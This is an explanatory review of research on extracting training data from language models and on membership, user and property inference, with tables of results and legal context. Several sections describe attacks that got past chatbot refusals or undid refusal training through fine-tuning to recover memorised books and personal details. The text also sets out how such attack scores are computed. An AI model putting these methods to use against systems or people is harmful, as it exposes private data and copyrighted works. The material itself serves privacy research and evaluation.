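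Cooper and colleagues reply that a text is a non-member only if the training data contained no near-duplicate of it. By that definition, most of the 40% were memorised. They add that a weakness in one test does not discredit claims that other researchers have calibrated against matched controls.

The first reply is consistent with Liu and colleagues' own findings. They also describe many of the surviving sequences as members of the training data under a different definition. Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both papers. The two sides disagree more about how to define membership than about what models do. Matched controls also account for the simple patterns if they include similar ones.

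The experiments limit what an extracted text can prove about its source. If a patient's phone number appears in both a clinic letter and a public directory, extracting the number does not show that the model was trained on the letter. Deleting a record and retraining the model from scratch may not prevent extraction either. If a hospital removed a letter from its files but left a lightly edited copy, the retrained model might still reproduce the letter.

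## How much training text can be drawn out of released models?

Researchers who study open models such as OLMo and Pythia can look up the training data and test the model on passages from it. Someone attacking a commercial model doesn't have that data and often can't see the model's probabilities. Since 2021, researchers without access to the training data have still recovered text from it, ranging from phone numbers to almost complete novels. The amount varies widely with the model and the text, and researchers disagree about what to count.

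### Fragments from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) published the first large attack of this kind in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They attacked GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. They had no particular training text in mind, so they generated 600,000 samples and looked for those the model had probably memorised.

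Ranking the samples by probability alone worked badly because GPT-2 also gives a high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated many times. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's probability with a second measure of predictability, such as the probability under a smaller version of GPT-2 or how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the sample. A sample was a good candidate for memorized training text if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but the program could barely compress it.

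They selected 1,800 high-ranking samples, searched the web for each, and worked with OpenAI to check likely matches against the training data. About a third, 604 samples, contained memorised text. Much of it was news, log files and software licences, but 46 samples named private individuals or other people outside news stories, and 32 gave contact details, some of them for businesses. One sample contained a person's name, email address, postal address, phone number and fax number.

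ChatGPT was harder to attack. Fine-tuning a chatbot to answer its user makes it less likely to continue the text in a prompt. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a prompt that got past this training, and with about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of web text they had assembled as a stand-in. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal details contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

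The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before they published. ChatGPT later began to respond to such prompts with a warning that they might violate its terms of use. But blocking a prompt does not remove anything from the weights. Cooper describes a later experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles, some longer than 50 tokens.

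### Whole books from commercial chatbots

By 2025, Cooper and others had recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They relied on beam search, which they could use because Meta had published the model's weights. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether a paying customer who sees only text answers could do something similar with four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

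In the first phase, the researchers gave a model part of a book's opening, usually taken from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They went on to the second phase only if the answer reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, but the researchers had to get past refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In the second phase, they supplied no more of the book's text and repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it indicated that the book had ended, or they reached a fixed number of requests.

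The result was a very long document that might match the original wording in some places and not in others. To measure how much of the book it reproduced, Ahmed and colleagues used near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages. A program first finds every run of words that the output and the book share. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words.

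If a model copies 60 words correctly, changes one, and copies the next 50, the program joins the two runs and counts 110 words. If the model instead alternates between 15 correct words and five incorrect ones for a page, the program counts none of them. It also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order. The measure therefore probably understates how much text was extracted, but it will rarely count a stock phrase as memorised.

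For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one run on each model gave these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests for more text | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

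For comparison, the longest string that Nasr's team got out of ChatGPT ran to a little over 4,000 characters, which is perhaps 700 words.

The table does not rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one to extract as much text as they could. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of every chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the model's 4.0% partly reflects where it began to refuse.

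This novel was also far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two that are not, and most experiments on the copyrighted books gave a recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. It reproduced at least 32% of each of three others. The attack on *The Duchess War*, a historical romance, failed in the first phase with all four models.

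Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's output for the same book had the right characters and much of the plot but no passage long enough to count, so it scored zero. Copyright can cover characters and plots as well as wording, but the measure was not designed to detect copied characters or plots.

The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had finished collecting the models' training data, and it failed the first phase with every model. This single control is weak evidence compared with the thousands of Wikipedia controls that Cooper and colleagues used for OLMo. The case for memorisation rests mainly on length, because a model is very unlikely to write 6,000 words of an existing novel, nearly word for word, from one opening sentence and a general sense of style.

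Ahmed and colleagues reported the results to the four companies in September 2025, and three acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, which may have been the usual retirement of an older model. In December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since been superseded, and the percentages cannot be applied to their successors, which have different training data, filters and refusal behavior.

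### The dispute over fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own texts, which changes the weights and can undo some of the training that makes the model refuse requests. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to look for memorised books. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a detailed plot summary into a full passage in a named author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books kept out of the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each summary.

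Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest matching passage in a single output from the three fine-tuned models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels brought out passages by more than 30 other authors, so the effect did not depend on learning one author's style. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well.

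Liu and colleagues also reported the figure of up to 85–90% of a book, which Cooper criticised for its five-word matches, its use of summaries that revealed content, and its missing controls. The counting method strengthens the objection to five-word matches. The software splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two. A phrase that matches in just one of tens of thousands of outputs counts as covered everywhere it occurs in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to expand.

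Liu and colleagues knew that summaries could leak wording, so they discounted any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this does not catch every leak. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Maria left the clinic and walked to the station", and the summary says that Maria, tired after her shift, left the clinic at dusk and then walked with her brother to the station. A model could easily write the novel's sentence from this summary. The nine-word match would survive the discount because the summary shares no five consecutive words with it.

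Liu and colleagues' control experiment shows how much the coverage measure can shift. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories, expecting little memorised text to surface, and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's coverage of the novel rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest run of matching words stayed at 18. Liu and colleagues described this extraction as close to zero. Cooper replies that they cannot treat 19.4% as negligible here and as a fifth of a book memorised elsewhere.

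A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds two analyses that bear on these objections. The first tests whether summaries that share more words with the original passage lead to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. This is evidence that the long matches are genuine, which Cooper had already accepted. It does little to support the coverage figure, because the analysis included only the longest match for each passage, not the many short ones that make up the total.

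The second analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. The fine-tuned models' actual coverage averaged 35% for books by the author in the fine-tuning data and 49% for books by other authors, so chance matches alone do not explain the results. But this comparison cannot show whether a book's own summary leaked its wording, because the unrelated outputs came from summaries of other books. Neither analysis includes a run of the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained, which is the control that Cooper asked for.

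The finding that still stands is that ordinary fine-tuning can bring out long memorised passages, including passages by authors who do not appear in the fine-tuning data. Cooper agrees that this is plausible on a large scale. The paper also found matches from a different part of the book than the one in the summary, which supports the finding because a summary of one chapter is unlikely to supply the wording of another. These made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's.

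The 85–90% figure is not a sound measure of how much of a book anyone could recover, because it pools fragments from about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, and someone would need the original to pick them out and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating this text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. He helped devise the rival measure that Ahmed and colleagues used, so he is not neutral, but his main objections rest on the paper's published code and numbers.

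### Text that appears once or twice

A famous novel is close to the best case for an attacker. Pirated copies, reviews and fans' quotations repeat its wording across the web, and repetition strengthens memorisation. Liu and colleagues found that coverage tended to be higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70), though their coverage measure has the faults just described. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Models can memorise almost none of a less famous book, as Cooper and colleagues found with *Killer Instinct*.

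Extracting a clinic letter that appeared once in the training data differs from extracting Harry Potter, because the attacker probably does not know how the letter begins and has no copy to check the output against. Models also invent realistic phone numbers and addresses, so an attacker who gets a patient's supposed number may have to call it to find out whether it is correct.

The same difficulty affects the research. Nasr's team confirmed an output by finding it in a collection of public web text, so every phone number they counted had already appeared on a public page. The leak can still cause harm, because the page's owner may since have taken the page down. If ChatGPT had reproduced a line from a private document that was not on the web, their method would not have recognised it.

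Personal details are usually too short for the 50-token standard, but a model is also unlikely to produce some short strings by coincidence. A model that has not memorised a ten-digit phone number would have about one chance in ten million of guessing it, even if it knew the three-digit area code. However, a model could work out an email address made from a person's name and employer. To show memorisation in that case, a researcher would have to find that the model produces correct addresses much more often for people in the training data than for comparable colleagues who are not.

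There is some direct evidence that rare text can be extracted. Several of the strings that Carlini's team recovered from GPT-2 were long random identifiers that appeared in only one training document, though more than once within it. An access key that a programmer left in a public file is the same kind of string, so a model could memorise it in the same way. The Enron emails that Hayes and colleagues extracted from Pythia are weaker evidence because, although they are real correspondence, they have been public for two decades and many people have copied them.

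These results show that pretraining can leave personal details and random strings in a model's weights. They do not give a rate for details that occur only once or twice in the training data, and a rate measured on bestselling novels would probably be much too high. Fine-tuning may raise the rate for some models. Liu and colleagues cite Borkar and others (2025), who saw earlier training data resurface in a similar way after fine-tuning on texts that contained personal details.

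### Models that fill in gaps

The attacks described so far target models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts from text with some tokens masked and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each gap. A court or regulator may release documents with names and phone numbers blacked out, and an attacker who suspects that such a model was trained on the originals can also ask it to fill the gaps.

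Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tried to extract training text from two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The exact pretraining data is not public, so the researchers fine-tuned both models on 10,000 Enron emails, in five passes, to have known text to look for. When the attacker had the redacted text, the models restored 2.5 to 4.5 times as large a share of the personal details as when given only the text preceding those details. LLaDA restored 40.5% of the email addresses.

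A left-to-right model of similar size, given the same fine-tuning, restored 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text with greedy decoding. It did better than LLaDA when the attacker sampled many candidate addresses and ranked them by how well they fitted the words on both sides. Diffusion models therefore do not clearly leak more, but a test that prompts them with only the start of a text underestimates how much can be extracted. In a separate test with ordinary training passages, prompting the model with both ends of a passage and asking for the middle extracted up to three times as many passages as prompting it with the first half. All these rates are for data from a small fine-tuning set that the models were trained on five times, so they cannot be taken as rates for pretraining data.

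### What depends on extraction in law

If a model's weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, the developer may have infringed copyright by making or distributing the model, even if a chatbot built on it refuses to recite the work.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics in the chatbot's answers and the lyrics memorised in its weights can be infringing copies. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was appealing.

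In the same month as the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued, among other things, that the model itself was an infringing copy when it reached British users. The judge rejected this argument because Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, infer that evidence of copies in the weights could have given the court grounds to find infringement. If they are right, a developer could face claims in every country where it offers such a model, wherever it trained the model. However, the judgment concerned one image model and does not decide what a language model's weights contain.

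American courts have approached the matter through fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had not shown, in either case, that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Evidence of extraction could lead to different rulings, so its quality matters. Cooper says he published his critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked him about the paper and wanted to cite it.

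He also warns against treating extraction as proof that a model takes sales from authors. Courts considering fair use ask whether the copy could replace the original in the market, and few readers would pay $120 to extract a slightly faulty copy of Harry Potter from a chatbot. But extracting three-quarters of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44, so cost alone is not a reliable defence.

Whether a model is anonymous matters in data protection law because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to qualify, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly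 from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

In the European Data Protection Board's view, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of a model trained unlawfully on personal data if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. If the model is not anonymous, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too.

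The experiments suggest that developers will struggle to prove that a model is anonymous. A chatbot's refusal of ordinary requests is weak evidence when a $200 attack or a round of fine-tuning can bypass it, and a failed extraction does not show that the weights contain no memorized personal data. For a model with published weights, the means reasonably likely to be used include everything that white-box access allows. The Board also lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer's tests should cover, so a developer may have to answer for what a model reveals about a person even if it never reproduces any of that person's data.

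## Can an attacker tell whose data was in the training set?

An attacker who already has a text can test whether the developer trained the model on it, even if the model never reproduces any of it. Authors and regulators can run the same test on a developer they suspect of using material without permission, but a false positive could lead them to accuse the developer wrongly.

### How the tests work

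*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes the standard evaluation as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a random text from the training data or from texts the developer did not use. The attacker receives the text and some access to the model, and returns a score for how likely the text is to be a member of the training data. The scores from many rounds give the attack's TPR, FPR and AUC. The game is fair only if the two sets of texts are alike in everything except membership. An attacker who ignored the model would then be right half the time on average, so any better result must come from information in the model.

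The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

L(x) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The attacker flags any text whose loss is below a threshold as training data. But some unseen texts are easy to predict, as the extraction tests showed, and some training texts are hard to predict. A letter full of rare drug names can have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

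Some attacks try to correct for this using only the target model's own probabilities. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens, on the theory that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a log-probability of −0.5 and two with −3 and −5. The average is −1.2, but with K set to 20 the score is −4, the average of the two lowest. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the loss and subtracts a multiple of the model's average uncertainty about the next token, because a low loss is weak evidence of membership if the model was almost certain what came next.

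Other attacks compare the target with a reference model. A text that is easy for both models is probably just easy, while one that is easy only for the target may be a member. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2022, does this with many reference models. The attacker trains them on random halves of a pool of texts, so that about half of the models train on any given text. For each text, the attacker collects the scores from the models that trained on it and fits a normal curve to them, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. The attacker does the same for the models that did not train on it, which gives μ_out and σ_out. If the target gives the text a score of *s*, then

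Λ(x) = N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N(*s*; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at *s*. A Λ of 1 is no evidence either way, and a large Λ suggests membership.

Suppose a letter's average log-probability per token has a mean of −2.12 across reference models trained on it and −2.20 across those that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's score is −2.10, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 6.8, so that score is nearly seven times as probable if the letter was in the training data as if it was not.

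An attacker who cannot train models on the text can use an "offline" version, which computes (*s* − μ_out)/σ_out to measure how far *s* lies above the scores of models that did not train on the text. With a single reference model, the attacker cannot estimate σ_out for each text and may assume it is the same for all texts. The attack then ranks texts by the target's score minus the reference model's score.

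### Benchmarks that measured the wrong thing

Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks on large pretrained models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that these evaluations separated members from non-members by the date when the developer stopped collecting data. In the WikiMIA benchmark, for example, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023.

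Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr exposed a flaw in the WikiMIA benchmark by training a classifier that only counted the words in each article and never queried the language model. Wang and colleagues report that it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on the benchmark. This was possible because articles from 2023 mention different people and events from older ones. A high score on WikiMIA may therefore mean only that an attack can tell old articles from new ones.

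Removing duplicates can cause a similar problem. The MIMIR benchmark takes its non-members from held-out data and discards any that overlap heavily with the training data. If two copies of a rare document both fall in the training set, the developer's clean-up deletes one. If both fall in the held-out set, both remain, because the benchmark compares held-out texts only with the training data. The two sets therefore differ for a reason unrelated to the model, and on some of these splits a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

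Attacks that use a model's internal calculations have the same problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses a classifier that other researchers trained on these calculations. It scored an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose makers had deliberately added test questions to the training data, with members and non-members from the same source.

Two benchmarks from 2026 separate members from non-members more carefully. *CheckMIABench* relies on developers shuffling the training data before training. A copy of the model saved partway through has processed only the texts before that point, and chance alone decided which texts those were. Wang and colleagues confirmed that classifiers without access to the model did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. They then ran six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights,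 and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The margin of error was about 0.025, so the benchmark could have missed a very small effect.

*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members with non-members for nine kinds of OLMo 2 training data, by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. It also rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50 at telling the matched sets apart, no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Among the best was the file-compression comparison that Carlini's team had used on GPT-2. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two sets, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

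Despite these findings, researchers still use benchmarks split by date. Ke and colleagues report that their uncertainty correction raised the average AUC by up to 3.5%, but some of their tests used WikiMIA and a similar benchmark built from old and new Stack Exchange posts. On those benchmarks, part of the gain could come from telling old texts from new ones.

### Thousands of reference models

The poor results on clean benchmarks could mean that the attacks were too weak or that pretraining left too little evidence to find. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running LiRA at a scale few attackers could afford. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, drawing on up to 100 million web texts, and used 128 reference models for most attacks.

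The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 when each model was trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to its size. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. For one model, doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing would probably not have changed the result much.

Repeated training on the same data made more difference. Attacks on a model with 44 million weights that processed the whole dataset once had an AUC of 0.620. When the researchers trained the same kind of model twice on half the data, so that the total amount of training stayed the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

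LiRA was also unreliable for individual texts. Its chance of correctly identifying a given member varied widely with the order of the training data and the particular model under attack, and was close to 50% for many members. An attacker might detect that one model was trained on a letter but miss this for another model trained on the same letter.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts that LiRA flagged most strongly were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training set. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore pass every extraction test and still reveal that a text was in its training data.

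### A coin flip for 7,814 pairs of documents

Hayes and colleagues trained small models from scratch. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, instead repeated part of the training of a released model, OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes the training data and the order in which the model processed it. AI2 first trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. The researchers re-ran all of mid-training but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text with their own documents. AI2's released model had processed the same text in the same order apart from those chunks, so it could serve as an almost ideal reference model.

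The researchers arranged their documents in 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair had the same kind of source, similar lengths and similar difficulty for the model before mid-training. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which one to insert and kept the other as a control. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The model processed each inserted document once. A search of the earlier training data had found no long passages in common with either document in a pair.

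A single exposure raised the inserted document's average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than its control's, which is like raising a token's probability from 50% to 51.1%. The inserted document gained more than its control in 85.4% of pairs. But the difference had a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, larger than the average effect, so the effect is easy to detect across thousands of documents but hard to detect in one.

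With the twin as the reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767. At an FPR of 1%, it caught only 3.8% of members, and at 0.1%, only 0.19%. No real attacker would have the twin, so the researchers also tested more realistic references:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best score) | 0.566 | Not estimated |
| AI2's published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
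| Model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Scores without a reference did little better than chance. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527, and none of these scores identified more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. Banaei and colleagues conclude that these scores mainly measure how hard a text is to predict. That may partly explain the better results on *OLMo-DETECT*, which does not match members and non-members by difficulty.

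The attack's success also varied widely by type of document. The 3.8% figure uses one threshold for all of them, and unseen scientific papers determined that threshold because they had the highest scores. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52.0% of the inserted Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. On average it caught 16.5%, or 31.4% if it also adjusted each document's score for the noise in its tokens. An attacker could do this only with known non-members from the same source and a reference model close to the twin.

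Documents that occurred more than once were much easier to detect. For scientific papers, at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 6% of members after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These rates are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two controls determined the threshold.

A document's effect faded as training continued. Documents inserted early in mid-training had at most 21% of their peak effect left by the end. AI2's later training, which turns the model into an assistant, removed little of what remained. After the researchers applied it to both models, 89% of the average effect survived, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

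### From a score to an accusation

When members are rare, most accusations based on the OLMo attack would be wrong. Suppose an attacker uses the twin and a single threshold to test 10,000 documents, of which 10% are members. At a TPR of 3.8%, the attack flags 38 of the 1,000 members. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so only 38 of the 128 accusations (about 30%) are right.

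A stricter threshold does not necessarily help. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same attack would flag about two members and nine non-members, so only about 17% of those flagged would be members. The version that adjusts for noise would flag about 29 members at this threshold, and roughly three-quarters of those it flagged would be members, but that estimate rests on the scores of about five controls. Banaei and colleagues used a procedure designed to keep non-members to 5% of those flagged. It flagged about two of the 4,832 members if 20% of the candidates were members, and essentially none if 5% or fewer were.

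*Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr, 2024) argues that an accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the document if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring this directly would require the same model trained without the document, but an outsider cannot retrain a commercial model or find out what else was in its data. The accuser has to rely on matched controls instead.

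In the OLMo experiment, the inserted scientific papers also raised the probabilities of similar papers that the researchers had not inserted. These unseen papers gained 0.0421 per token compared with the twin, while insertion itself added only 0.0232. An accuser who used Stack Exchange posts as controls for a scientific paper would mistake this general increase for evidence that the paper was in the training set.

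Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing one document, because random differences between documents average out. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs an accuser would need for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The number is roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² / (0.0221 / 0.0309)² ≈ 12.1

which rounds up to 13. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.842 sets the chance of detection, and the denominator is the squared ratio of the average effect to its standard deviation. A newspaper with thousands of articles might therefore show that a developer used its archive, while a patient with one letter could not rely on such a test.

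The number applies only when the pairs are well matched and the reference is close to the twin. Testing more documents does not average out differences between sources. When the researchers compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 scientific papers they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

Braun describes another test for whole collections that does not need non-members. The items in a benchmark could appear in any order, so a model that gives a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones has probably processed the published file. The test gives a valid false-alarm rate, but it cannot detect training on the items one at a time or in paraphrased form.

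Braun argues that only random insertion makes the comparison exact. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random, puts it in the letters it shares with a contractor and keeps the other 999 secret. If the contractor did not train on the letters, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model would give the shared code the highest probability of all 1,000. This holds whatever else was in the training data, so it answers the objection of Zhang and his co-authors. But the hospital must insert the code before the contractor trains the model, so it cannot use this method for letters it has already shared.

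### Small private datasets

A firm that fine-tunes a model usually makes several training passes over a few thousand documents, so each document influences the model far more than a single web page does in pretraining. If the firm started from a public model, an attacker can also download that model and use it as a reference that differs from the target only by the fine-tuning.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) detects training texts with a score that needs no extra training. The score uses only tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. Training adjusts the weights most where the model predicts badly, but it pushes directly towards the correct token only for texts in the training set. For each of these tokens, the attacker subtracts the public model's log-probability for the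 correct token from the fine-tuned model's. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at five tokens are +0.4, +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3, or 3.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 short passages of news text. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of members that the attack identified at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

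| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

If 10% of the candidates were members, the attack on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 model would be right about 92% of the time when it flagged a candidate as a member, compared with 30% in the OLMo example. With LoRA the figure would be about 66%, though the researchers tried only one LoRA configuration and others may leak more or less. In a separate test on GPT-2-XL, the attack identified 54.1% of members after a single pass over the data, so stopping early would not have prevented the leak.

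Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also improved on the average loss. Fine-tuning most improved the model's predictions of specialist terms that occur throughout the dataset, in members and non-members alike, and these terms dominated the average. Their attack slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts the window better than the public model does, ignoring by how much. Across eleven datasets, it raised the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack to 14.6%. That is far below 99.0%, so the risk from fine-tuning depends heavily on the data and the training method.

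Both attacks need the probability of every token in the text under test, so ordinary chat answers are not enough. Attackers can also run membership tests on retrieval stores, but these work differently because the documents are outside the model's weights.

### User inference

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested how well an attacker can identify contributors from fresh samples of their writing. With *m* samples, their score is

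T = (1/*m*) × Σ log [p_target(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the samples and the reference is the model before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model predicts a person's new writing unusually well, it probably trained on something similar by the same person.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on part of the users in each of three datasets and held back some of each user's texts for the attack. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for the senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news websites, which they treated as users, and 0.56 for Reddit commenters. At an FPR of 1%, the attack identified only 4.4% of the Enron senders. This estimate is rough because the dataset has just 136 senders, so an FPR of 1% allows at most one false alarm.

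In a simplified mathematical model, Kandpal and colleagues show that the expected score is at most the user's share of the fine-tuning data multiplied by a measure of how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. Someone who writes little in an ordinary style is therefore hard to detect. Enron senders, by contrast, each contributed a large share of the data, and their emails contained names and signatures. Adding a ten-token phrase to every comment by a Reddit user raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65, so a habitual sign-off can make a person easier to find. The attacker does not need much of a person's writing, since a single email per sender gave an AUC of 0.73.

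### Property inference

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested property inference in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* They fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, with the share of female patients set to 30%, 50% or 70%. They then prompted each model with a general opening line, collected thousands of generated conversations and used another model to label each patient as male or female. The share of female patients in the generated conversations was the attacker's estimate of the share in the training data.

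For a Llama-3 model that had learned to write both sides of the conversation, the average error was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. About 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two points. Asking the model directly for the percentage gave errors of 4 to 18 points.

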